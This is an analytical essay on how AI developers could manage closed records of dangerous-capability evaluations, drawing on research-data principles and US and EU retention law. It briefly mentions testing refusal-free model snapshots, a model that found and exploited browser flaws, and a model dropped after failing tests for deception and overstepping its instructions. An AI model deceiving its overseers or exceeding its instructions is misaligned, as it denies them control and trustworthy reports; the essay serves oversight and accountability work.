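# Keeping dangerous-capability evaluation records without releasing them: can the research-data principle "manage everything, share what you can" govern AI developers?

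## The data-management principle and the records that evaluations leave

Developers of the most capable AI models test them, usually before release, for the ability to help people cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's computers. Each test leaves a record of the questions or tasks, the model version, the settings, the logs of the model's output, the grades, and the reasoning that led from the grades to a decision. Developers publish a summary and keep most of the rest private, partly because a full account of how a model helped design a pathogen could help someone else design one.

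Scientists have dealt with data they cannot release, such as patients' files or the locations of endangered species, for much longer than AI developers have. Research data managers have a working rule for these cases: "manage everything, share what you can."

### The principle and its sources

John Borghi states the rule plainly in *Supporting Scientific Data*, an online guide for researchers that Borghi calls still "quite drafty". Its page *Good Data Management Practice* lists ten principles, the eighth of which is that "all data must be managed" but not all of it "necessarily needs to be shared (openly)". Borghi's reason for holding data back is to protect human subjects, and Borghi adds that researchers typically need to share only the materials underlying a finding. Other principles are also relevant to AI testing. Borghi counts as data everything somebody would need to trace where a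 finding came from, including descriptions of data. Data practices also need to be audited and revisited over time. Borghi offers all ten principles as ways of thinking, not as requirements.

British funders, universities and publishers had already worked out a fuller version of this principle in the UK Open Research Data Forum's *Concordat on Open Research Data* (2016). The Concordat treats openness as good in itself but accepts reasons to limit it, including privacy, confidentiality, cost and "security or other risks". In such cases it recommends managed access, where a custodian decides who may see the data and on what terms, and it allows tighter controls for more sensitive data. Researchers who withhold data must justify each case individually, never by a blanket rule, and should decide under a "verifiable and transparent process of oversight" at their institution. The Concordat also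 qualifies Borghi's "all", on the grounds that good management implies some data is not worth preserving, so managing a file can mean deleting it for a stated reason.

The European Union's version of the principle is "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", which the Vienna university TU Wien quotes from the European Commission's data guidelines for the Horizon 2020 research programme. Its successor, Horizon Europe, legally obliges all grantees to follow this principle. According to *Open science in Horizon Europe*, from the European Research Executive Agency (REA), open access to data is the default, but grantees may close data if they explain why in the project's data management plan. Accepted grounds include security rules, privacy, trade secrets and the grantees' own plans to exploit the results commercially. Commercial interest is a far wider ground than the protection of human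 subjects, and a developer that could invoke it freely could close nearly anything. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) likewise expect good data management and, separately, as much appropriate sharing as possible, "with justified limitations or exceptions".

The usual answer to what outsiders should see of closed data comes from *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship* (Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues, 2016). FAIR stands for findable, accessible, interoperable (fit to combine with other data) and reusable, and "accessible" here does not mean open to all. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that publishing a rich description of highly sensitive data, with clear rules on how to apply for access, achieves a good deal of FAIRness even if the data itself is never released. They give the example of Dataverse, a program for running data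 archives, which keeps a dataset's description public even after the archive restricts or removes the data. The University of Cambridge advises its researchers to release a questionnaire if they cannot release people's answers to it. That advice works badly for a test of bioweapons knowledge, because the questions may be as sensitive as the answers.

### Two duties, and what each is for

Managing data means storing, organising, describing and protecting it so that authorised people can find and use it years later. Sharing means releasing it for somebody else to use. Borghi separates the two in *Understanding Data Management*, the guide's opening chapter, and defines sharing more broadly than everyday speech does, to cover everything from sending a file to one statistician to putting data on the open web.

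Institutions ask researchers to manage and share data so that others can check results and reuse the data, and so that researchers can be held to account. Two of Borghi's imagined cases help show how much of this management can achieve alone. In one, a team member mislabels a file that explained a decision in the analysis. Nobody can find it, so the team has to run the whole analysis again to account for what it did. Better management would have prevented that with no outsider involved. In the other, a researcher moves a set of values into the wrong column of a spreadsheet, and the team publishes. The mistake comes to light only because an interested colleague asks for the data, and a retraction follows. Even excellent storage would not have helped there, because it would have preserved the values in the wrong column.

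Reuse depends even more on sharing. Wilkinson and colleagues call good data management "not a goal in itself" and value it because it lets the wider community later use the data to make discoveries. If no outsider will ever reuse a dataset, much of their case for managing it no longer applies, but some still does, because an organisation can reuse its own records, for instance to compare a new AI model with last year's.

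The important concept for accountability is provenance, the documented trail of where data came from, how people changed it and where it has been. Borghi compares it to a chain of custody for evidence. A supervisor, regulator or court can use this trail to reconstruct what happened, but only if they have access to it and its keeper has not secretly rewritten it.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation is

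A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could materially help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In a process called elicitation, testers try to find the most the model can do by choosing prompts, supplying tools, allowing plenty of computation, and often using a version of the model without its trained refusals.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers all the main kinds. A system card is a model report, the document a developer issues about a model's tests and risks. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic ran several of the biology tests on an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot instead, because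 refusals would have lowered the scores.

The simplest kind of evaluation is a question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Anthropic used one called the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety. It consists of multiple-choice questions about virology, some with images. Human experts averaged 0.221 on it, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. A benchmark leaves behind the questions, the key, the model's answers and the software that ran the test. Anthropic had recently updated that software. Claude Opus 5 had scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 had scored 0.56 with the old version, but they scored 0.55 and 0.59 with the new one, reversing their order. Anthropic considers differences of this size meaningless, which seems fair. Still, someone who had the scores but not the software version could mistake a change in the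 software for a change in the model.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two long virology tasks in which the model had a goal and some tools and worked through many steps without help. Each task covered the design of a complete process for acquiring a pathogen. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. In a third test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies and still assemble into a virus. It met all five grading criteria for one pathogen out of ten. For this test, Anthropic distrusts its own automatic grader, which may reject designs that could work and pass designs that would not produce a functioning virus. Anyone correcting those grades would need the designs themselves.

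The largest record an agent task leaves is the transcript, the full log of what the model was given and what it produced or did. A transcript can be hazardous in a way that a score cannot. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of the company's Astra model on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. During the test, the model found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI was still disclosing them to the software's maintainers when it published. Until the maintainers fix such flaws, anyone who obtains the transcript can use them too.

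In expert red-teaming, specialists try to develop a harmful plan with the model's help and then judge how much it helped. Anthropic's panel used a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists rated Mythos 5.1 as equal to its predecessor and comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic published the ratings as dots on a chart, which doesn't show why the third chemist gave a 0. That chemist's conversation with the model and any notes might explain the score, as might a comparison with the other two chemists' conversations.

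Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people. In the strict form, one group attempts a task with the model and a comparable group attempts it without, and the difference between their results is the uplift. Anthropic's system card describes a looser trial in which every team had the model. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had experts in plant disease and three had general microbiologists, and the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model, but with no comparison group, this is their opinion and not a measurement of uplift. Such trials leave the participants' work, the graders' marks and personal information about both. Borghi's original ground for closure, the protection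 of human subjects, therefore applies alongside misuse risk, the added chance or scale of deliberate harm that releasing the record would cause.

The evaluation record is everything a developer keeps from such a test, including the decisions based on it. A closed record is one that the developer keeps but does not release to the public.

### From a score to a release decision

Many developers have committed in writing to act on evaluation results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose severe risk and so call for new protections. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Under such a policy, the developer compares its evaluation results with the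 thresholds and then releases the model, adds safeguards or holds it back.

Comparing test results with thresholds takes a good deal of judgement. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage, and the higher one if it could replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had passed the lower threshold. It assumed the model had and applied the matching safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests and security against theft of the model. It judged that the model had not reached the higher threshold, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. In another test, of automated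 influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to distinguish between strong models and the targets were simulated people. That classification may well be right, but readers of the system card cannot check it.

Bad evaluation results sometimes delay a developer's work. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after early evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra. A model at that level can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance. OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security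 requirements. By 1 September it had concluded that the model had reached that level, and it reported delaying parts of the development and release while it strengthened safeguards. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

Outsiders take some part in this. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) concerns a later OpenAI model, which SecureBio could access from 26 October, three weeks before the public. With the production safeguards on, the model refused all requests to help evade DNA screening, but an early variant with the surrounding biological filters switched off rarely refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every one. This work is useful, but testing a model is different from examining the records of OpenAI's own tests. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house.

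In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did badly in tests for deception and for overstepping its instructions. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jasper Jackson (2026) praised the decision but argued that a private company should not make it. His objection can be extended to the evidence, because a developer commonly sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and then holds the only full record of that work.

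In ordinary science, the duty to manage data and the duty to share it support each other, because researchers who know that a stranger may ask for their data have a reason to keep it in order. Misuse risk rules out most sharing of records from dangerous-capability evaluations, and commercial secrecy rules out some more. The question is whether managing the records can still keep results checkable and reusable, and the people who produced them accountable, when the duty to share is largely suspended and the company being tested keeps the records.

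## Deciding what to record so that a result can be checked later

Even a developer that keeps its evaluation records closed has to decide before a test starts what to record, because nobody can recover a transcript that the software never saved. The right choice depends on what a later checker, inside or outside the company, would want to do.

### Three kinds of recheck

Someone who doubts a result can regrade the answers, rerun the test or repeat the study. Regrading means marking the model's old answers again, which does not require the model and so stays possible as long as the files survive. Rerunning means giving the same model the same test under the same conditions to see whether it gets the same score. Repeating means running a new study of the question behind the test, with new items and perhaps new experts, and only this can reveal that the original test measured the wrong thing.

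| Recheck | What the record must hold |
|---|---|
| Regrading | Every test item; the full transcript of every attempt; the answer key or marking guide; the grader, meaning either the human graders' instructions and individual marks or the grading software's version and prompt |
| Rerunning | All of the above, plus the exact model version; which safeguards were on; the tools and prompts; the sampling settings, which control randomness in the output; the limits on time, computation and attempts |
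| Repeating | The threat model; the protocol, including any threshold set in advance; how the testers chose items and participants; what they excluded and why |
| Any of these | Failed and abandoned runs; disputes over what the results meant; the decision taken, with its date and the people responsible |

The threat model is the developer's account of who might cause harm, how, and where the AI model would help them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists many of the same entries as things a model report should disclose.

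A checker may need details that seem minor when they are recorded, such as the exact model version. Without it, SecureBio's opposite results for two variants of GPT-6.2 Astra would seem to contradict each other.

### What a single percentage leaves out

In an invented example, a developer gives a model 200 questions, asks each one ten times, and finds that 62% of the 2,000 answers are correct. The developer's alarm threshold is 65%. If all 2,000 answers are independent, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the score) is √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 2,000), or 1.1 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 60% to 64%, so the model appears to be below the threshold.

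However, a model's ten answers to the same question will probably be mostly right or mostly wrong, depending on whether it knows the answer. If the ten answers to each question always agree, the developer has 200 pieces of evidence, not 2,000. The standard error is then √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200), or 3.4 points, and the interval runs from about 55% to 69%, which includes the threshold.

Most real tests fall somewhere in between. Statisticians measure the agreement between answers to the same question with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when the answers are independent and 1 when they always match. With ten answers per question, the standard error is √(1 + 9ρ) times what it would be for independent answers. In this example, a ρ of about 0.11 is enough to raise the top of the interval to 65, so a fairly weak tendency to repeat answers would change the conclusion. Calculating ρ requires item-level records,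 which show how the model did on each question in each run, because it can't be worked out from the 62% figure alone.

The wider interval assumes that the 200 questions represent a larger body of knowledge. If the developer cared only about these questions, there would be no uncertainty about the score of a model that always gave the same answers. But thresholds for weapons or hacking concern the larger body, so the wider interval is normally the relevant one.

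The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete reliably, then redraws its tasks and runs at random 1,000 times to measure how much the estimate moves. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) applies a similar method to a ranking of eight models by how consistently they listed a prompt's rules and conditions from run to run. The worst model stayed last in 99% of the redraws, but the top two kept their places in only 68%. The top model's position depended on just three prompts.

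### How much the set-up changes a score

The CORE-Bench benchmark tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. In December 2025 the team that runs it reported three scores for the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The model scored 42% with the team's own scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results of its actions) and 78% with Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code. The second score rose to 95% after the team reviewed answers that its automatic grader had rejected, accepted those on eight tasks, and removed a ninth task because its data was no longer online.

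The last 17 points came almost entirely from regrading, which the team could do because it had the model's answers. Many of the grading errors had gone unnoticed while models were weak. The best score was around 20% when the team built the benchmark, and few agents got far enough to find a correct method that the grading didn't allow for. Grading errors could easily go unnoticed in a test of dangerous capabilities too, because a low score reassures people and gives them little reason to read the failed attempts.

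No simple correction would convert scores from one scaffold to the other. Claude Code raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4 by 14 points and Sonnet 4.5 by 18, but Claude Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points worse with it. Sometimes the choice seems to hardly matter. According to METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), neither Claude Code nor Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, outperformed METR's default scaffolds in measurements of how long a task Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete. Opus 4.5 therefore gained a great deal from Claude Code on one set of tasks and apparently nothing on another. A tester cannot know in advance which case applies, so the record should include the scaffold.

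The record should also include the amount of computation allowed, which testers usually cap in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. For UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security company Irregular each reran some of their private hacking tests with much larger budgets than usual. The models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt, and each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. As an illustration, UK AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a danger threshold. The samples were too small to measure the true success rates precisely, but the tests clearly showed that success rates rose with larger budgets.

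McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for the same effect outside hacking. They tested six models on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, with budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether its submissions were correct and five times without. Scores on three benchmarks kept rising well past the usual budgets, while larger budgets made less difference on the other two. Feedback helped most on two of the five benchmarks. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, so a fixed cap may increasingly understate what models can do as they improve.

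These results are a reason to log how many tokens the model had used at each submission. A later reader can then estimate the score at any smaller budget without running anything, which would not be possible from final scores at one budget.

### Failed runs, exclusions and the decision

Sarkar's study gives testers a good reason to keep runs that crashed, which they are tempted to throw away. An earlier version had reported that models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, were inaccessible. Sarkar later found that the most likely cause was a setting in the study's own software, which cut off any reply that took longer than 60 seconds and logged it as a connection failure. Models that reason at length before answering could easily exceed that limit. By then the provider had withdrawn the models, so Sarkar retracted the finding without being able to establish the cause. A developer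 could make the same mistake in a more serious setting by scoring a timed-out attempt at a cyberattack as a failure, which would make the model look safer than it is.

The rules for combining results need recording as well. Sarkar had measured some prompts more than once and could count either the result from the session with the larger budget or the earliest result. Both rules are reasonable, but switching between them changed the figures for four of the eight models and moved the share of perfectly consistent results from 28% to 20.5%. At one stage Sarkar had applied the earliest-result rule without writing it down. A developer could innocently do the same while assembling results against a release deadline, and if the score lay near a threshold, the choice of rule might determine which side it fell on.

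Software can't log the reasoning that follows an evaluation, so people have to write it down at the time. When Anthropic's three chemists disagreed about Mythos 5.1, somebody had to decide what to make of it. A later checker would want to know how the developer weighed the disagreement, whether it set its thresholds before or after it saw the scores, and what it did as a result. People may be reluctant to record internal dissent, since the note would be awkward if the model later caused harm, but it is also the part of the record that would be hardest to reconstruct from other sources.

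### What a working log format saves

Testers can use an existing format for the technical part of the record. UK AISI publishes an evaluation program called Inspect, which McFadyen and colleagues used for their main experiment. As UK AISI's *Log Files* explains, Inspect writes a log for every task it evaluates. The log records the task, model, settings, aggregate results, tokens used and any error. For each test item, it also records the input, the model's output, the target answer and the score.

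Inspect writes a log even when a run fails or someone interrupts it, and a retry creates a new file without overwriting the old one. When a reviewer corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original value and can store the reviewer's name and reason alongside the new one. Inspect also has a command that extracts an old run's complete configuration into a file for rerunning the test. A developer that kept these logs would have nearly everything it needed to regrade a test and much of what it needed to rerun it.

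To save space, however, Inspect by default records the raw exchange with the model's provider only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that produced errors. Developers testing for dangerous capabilities should probably turn on the option to save every exchange. Inspect also identifies a model by name, and as Sarkar points out, a researcher who requests a hosted model by name cannot prove which version produced the response. A developer holds the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so it can record a digital fingerprint of the exact file it tested.

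Inspect has no dedicated top-level field for the threat model, the exclusions or the decision. Testers can attach tags and notes, but they have to remember to. The software is also still changing, and in an update issued after 25 October 2026, UK AISI fixed a fault that had made some truncated logs read as empty. The record should therefore include the version of the logging software, and somebody should occasionally open old files to check that they still work.

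### When the developer retires the model

Rerunning a test requires the model, and most outsiders only rent access to it. *When the Model Retires* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, where users can keep an old version of a library for as long as they like. Once a developer shuts down a hosted model, every request to it fails. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, o1 and several other models for shutdown on 23 October 2026. According to trackers the study cites, model lifetimes have shortened from 18–24 months to 6–12 months.

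According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's platforms will stop serving Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. Outsiders who depend on those platforms will then be unable to rerun the CORE-Bench test on that model. A rerun can also fail while the model is still available. For example, the version of Anthropic's interface dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets the "temperature", a common control on how random the model's answers are. A tester who needed the original setting would have to send the request another way.

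Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, measured how often model retirement affects published science. They used a language model to search the abstracts of biomedical papers and found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models. In 42% of these, the developer had retired the model by the time the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. In Sarkar's study, the provider withdrew four of the eight ranked models within ten weeks of the measurements. Sarkar could go on analysing them only because the study had saved 293 raw outputs, and even those were incomplete because Sarkar had added the option to save them partway through the work.

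A developer that keeps its models' weights is in a stronger position than these researchers. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It retires models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in proportion to their number, but storing the weights is cheap by comparison.

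Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise ends if the company ceases to exist, and suggests that Anthropic could arrange for someone else to take over the weights. Developers also often run their most important tests on versions they never release, such as Anthropic's "helpful-only" snapshot. The promise covers that snapshot only if Anthropic counts testing as significant internal use, which the wording leaves open. A developer that wants its dangerous-capability results to remain rerunnable should keep the version it tested.

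Keeping the weights is not enough either. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) warns that providers may update other components around a hosted model, with unpredictable effects on its behaviour. In a dangerous-capability test, these components would include the filters that block harmful requests. The developer would need to keep those filters, the scaffold and the test environment together with the weights. Tasks can also depend on outside resources, and CORE-Bench lost one because a single web address stopped working.

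### How fast unarchived data disappear

If the model is no longer available, the saved outputs become the main evidence, and experience in other sciences suggests that people are bad at looking after such files informally. For *The availability of research data declines rapidly with article age* (2013), Vines, Albert and colleagues requested the data behind 516 biology papers. The papers were 2 to 22 years old and all used the same kind of statistical analysis on measurements of plants or animals. The team obtained 101 datasets, about a fifth, and learned that another 20 existed but their owners would not share them.

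Among authors who said what had become of their data, the odds that it still existed fell by 17% with each year of the paper's age. All 30 such datasets from 2011 survived, but only two of the six from 1991. Because the 1991 sample is so small, the yearly trend is more reliable than that end point. Some authors had lost the data outright, in one case with a stolen computer. Others thought it might be in a parent's attic, or had it on floppy disks they could no longer read. Older papers' authors were no less likely to reply when their email address worked, so unwillingness to reply does not explain the trend. A later study, *Estimating the reproducibility of social learning research published between 1955 and 2018*, found a similar decline in that field, with the chance of recovering a paper's data halving every 5.7 years.

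Vines and colleagues recommend that journals make authors deposit their data in a public archive. Developers cannot do that with closed records, but having an archive may matter more than making it public. *Measuring data rot* examined links to data that researchers at one university had already shared, and found that the odds of the data being available fell by only 2.6% a year. This rate is not strictly comparable with the one Vines and colleagues found, since theirs depends on authors' replies and this one on working links. But half of the 14 links to the publisher's site ScienceDirect had failed, which suggests that data lasts when somebody has the job of preserving it. An AI developer could give somebody that job without releasing anything. If it leaves transcripts on the laptops of the staff who ran the tests, it should expect to lose them at a rate closer to that of the biologists'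 data.

### The cost, and tests that may be too dangerous to write down

A single Inspect log file can reach several gigabytes, although UK AISI says recent changes have cut typical logs of agent tasks to about a tenth of their former size. At its limit of 50 million tokens, UK AISI paid about $10 on average for each attempt at a hacking task. At that rate, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its suite would cost around $3,500. Storing the logs should cost much less, so a developer gains little by discarding transcripts and planning to rerun the test if anybody asks. The case for keeping records is even stronger for tests that involve people. If the biologists in Anthropic's crop-disease trial repeated it, they would already know what they learned the first time. The main expense of keeping records is probably staff time, particularly for writing down exclusions and disagreements while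 everyone is hurrying towards a release.

One objection to recording everything is that some test results should not exist in writing at all, however little it costs to store them. A file of the successful designs from Anthropic's DNA-fragment test would be very useful to an attacker and could be copied in seconds. Anyone who stole a version of the developer's model without safeguards could also generate the designs again, but they would have to work out what to ask and which answers to believe. A graded transcript would give them the questions and show which answers were right.

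This objection justifies exceptions, but not a general habit of keeping less. Testers can sometimes substitute a harmless organism for a dangerous one, or stop a task before its final step, though either change makes the test less realistic. Where an output is itself hazardous, a second grader can mark it independently before anyone deletes it. The output can't be regraded after that, but the second marking still catches some mistakes while they can be corrected. Other records become less dangerous over time. Once users have installed fixes for the V8 flaws that OpenAI's model found, the transcript of that test will be far less useful to an attacker, so the developer doesn't need to destroy it.

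When a developer deletes something, it should keep the item-level grades and a note of what it removed, when, why and on whose authority. The Concordat treats deletion for a stated reason as compatible with good data management. Without such a note, someone checking the result later could not tell whether the developer had removed a transcript to protect the public or to hide a bad result.

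## How long records must be kept, and what the law requires

No US law now in force specifically requires AI developers to keep transcripts of their dangerous-capability evaluations. American legislators have mostly regulated the documents that developers publish, and they require developers to keep whatever they redact. The European Union requires developers to keep more records for longer, but even there the main duty is to keep a description of each test.

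The European texts are the AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. California has Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) in December 2025, and an amendment of March 2026 replaced its contents with those of the New York State Legislature's *RAISE Act*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill in Congress.

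| Instrument | What the developer must keep | For how long | Who may see it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Detailed descriptions of evaluations, their results and the model's safeguards | At least 10 years after the model goes on the EU market | The European Commission's AI Office, on request | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
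| California's SB 53 | Passages redacted from published documents | 5 years | Nobody named | $1 million per violation, but failure to keep is not on the list of violations |
| New York State Senate text of RAISE, as signed | The full safety protocol, and test records detailed enough to replicate the tests | Deployment plus 5 years | State officials could see the protocol; nobody named for the test records | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |
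| New York State Legislature text of RAISE, as amended | Passages redacted from published documents | 5 years | Nobody named | $1 million, then $3 million, but failure to keep is not on the list |
| U.S. House of Representatives bill | Redacted passages; audit reports; assessment reports and their supporting materials | 5 years, or deployment plus 5 years for audit reports | Commerce Department, Attorney General, auditors | $1 million per violation per day, with a gap for supporting materials |

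### Ten years in the European Union

The Code's Safety and Security chapter is for developers whose models the AI Act classes as posing "systemic risk", in practice the most capable models. Under Measure 10.1, they keep detailed descriptions of the model's design, how it fits into larger systems, the evaluations and their results, and the safeguards. They retain this documentation for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. They also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and why they chose particular methods, which covers some of the human reasoning that logging software cannot capture.

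Under Measure 10.2, developers publish summaries of their safety framework and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summaries leave out details that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office can see much more than the public. This arrangement is fairly close to "manage everything, share what you can", with a regulator as the main outside reader.

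The Code requires some of the evaluation record itself, not just a detailed description. The model reports that developers send to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In the invented test with 2,000 answers, five samples would be 0.25% of the record. If a grading fault had affected 5% of the answers, five random samples would have only about a 23% chance of including an affected answer (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23). The AI Office would need 59 samples for a 95% chance. It may ask for more samples, so a prudent developer will keep its transcripts, but the Code sets no clear period for keeping the full set.

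The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. The fines come from the AI Act itself, under which the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and fine a company that refuses or supplies false ones. A developer that has not signed must show that it meets the Act's requirements in some other way. The Act also requires developers based outside the Union to appoint a representative there, who must keep the model's technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years. That documentation includes evaluation results, so an American company cannot avoid the ten-year period altogether by refusing to sign.

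### Five years for redacted passages in California

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they deploy a new model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that redacts something must, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

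Five years is a reasonable time to keep a sentence redacted from a report, but the statute does not specify when that period begins. It also gives no official a specific right to read the redacted text, though the state's attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation. A large developer faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own framework, but losing the redacted text is not among the listed grounds for a penalty.

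The false-statement rule gives developers an indirect reason to keep records. A developer has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which is easier to prove with the test logs. However, the logs might also prove the opposite, so a developer that doubted its own statement would have a reason to discard them.

### New York's test-record duty and its repeal

New York briefly had a much stronger rule on paper. The New York State Senate text required a large developer, before deploying a frontier model, to record information on the specific tests and results it had used to assess the model, in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". The developer had to keep this record for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years. California's legislature had passed nearly the same wording in 2024 in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

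This standard would have covered most of what a tester needs to rerun a test, such as the items, tools and settings, but it might not have covered the transcripts a checker needs to regrade one. Somebody can replicate a procedure without seeing the model's original answers, and a developer might have argued that "test results" meant only the scores. The phrase "as and when reasonably possible" also gave the developer some leeway. A court or the attorney general might have rejected these arguments, but transcripts would have been more clearly covered if the drafters had named them.

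The signed text also gave outsiders less access than its wording about third parties suggests. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask for the safety protocol, the document in which a developer describes its precautions and testing procedure, with only the redactions that federal law required. Neither they nor anyone else had an equivalent right to the test records. The reference to third parties set how much detail the records had to contain, but those parties would not necessarily have received any of it.

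The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation of any of these duties and up to $30 million for later ones, as well as a court order to comply. The same penalties would have applied to destroying test records early.

In March 2026, before the state had applied this article to anyone, the amendment replaced it with a new one that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and drops the duty to keep test records. The New York State Legislature text follows SB 53 closely, in places word for word. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess dangerous capabilities, and must summarise each assessment and its results when they deploy a model. The only information they must retain is what they redact from those publications, again for five years. The new penalties are a tenth of the old ones and, as in California, do not apply to failure to retain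 this information.

A duty to keep test records might still return in two ways. First, a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own published framework, so a promise there to archive its transcripts would be enforceable. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to leave the promise out. Second, the amendment creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with power to make rules, including further "reporting or publication requirements". Whether that power covers record-keeping is arguable, because requiring a company to report something is different from requiring it to keep the evidence.

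There are respectable arguments for the change. A company that works in both states can now follow nearly the same rules in each, and smaller penalties make it less likely that a clerical failure will lead to a very expensive lawsuit. Instructions detailed enough for a stranger to repeat a bioweapons test may also be dangerous in themselves. But the signed version never required anyone to publish them, so legislators could have addressed that risk by adding security requirements for storage.

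The figure of five years recurs in these rules, but how long a developer must keep records also depends on when the five years start. If a developer released a model and a partly redacted report on 1 January 2027 and retired the model a year later, SB 53 and the amended New York law would presumably let it discard the redacted passages at the start of 2032. The signed New York version would have required the developer to keep the test records until 2033, and the EU Code would require it to keep the Code's descriptions until at least 2037. The signed version might have required much longer retention if the developer had released the model's weights for anyone to download, since it is hard to say when such a model stops being available.

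### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, is the most ambitious of the American texts on outside access, but it is still a proposal and not yet binding. Its sponsors include Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who had earlier released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with state laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that members introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 and that the House referred it to two committees, with no further action listed by early September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing in late August for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. *11 AI Bills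 Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

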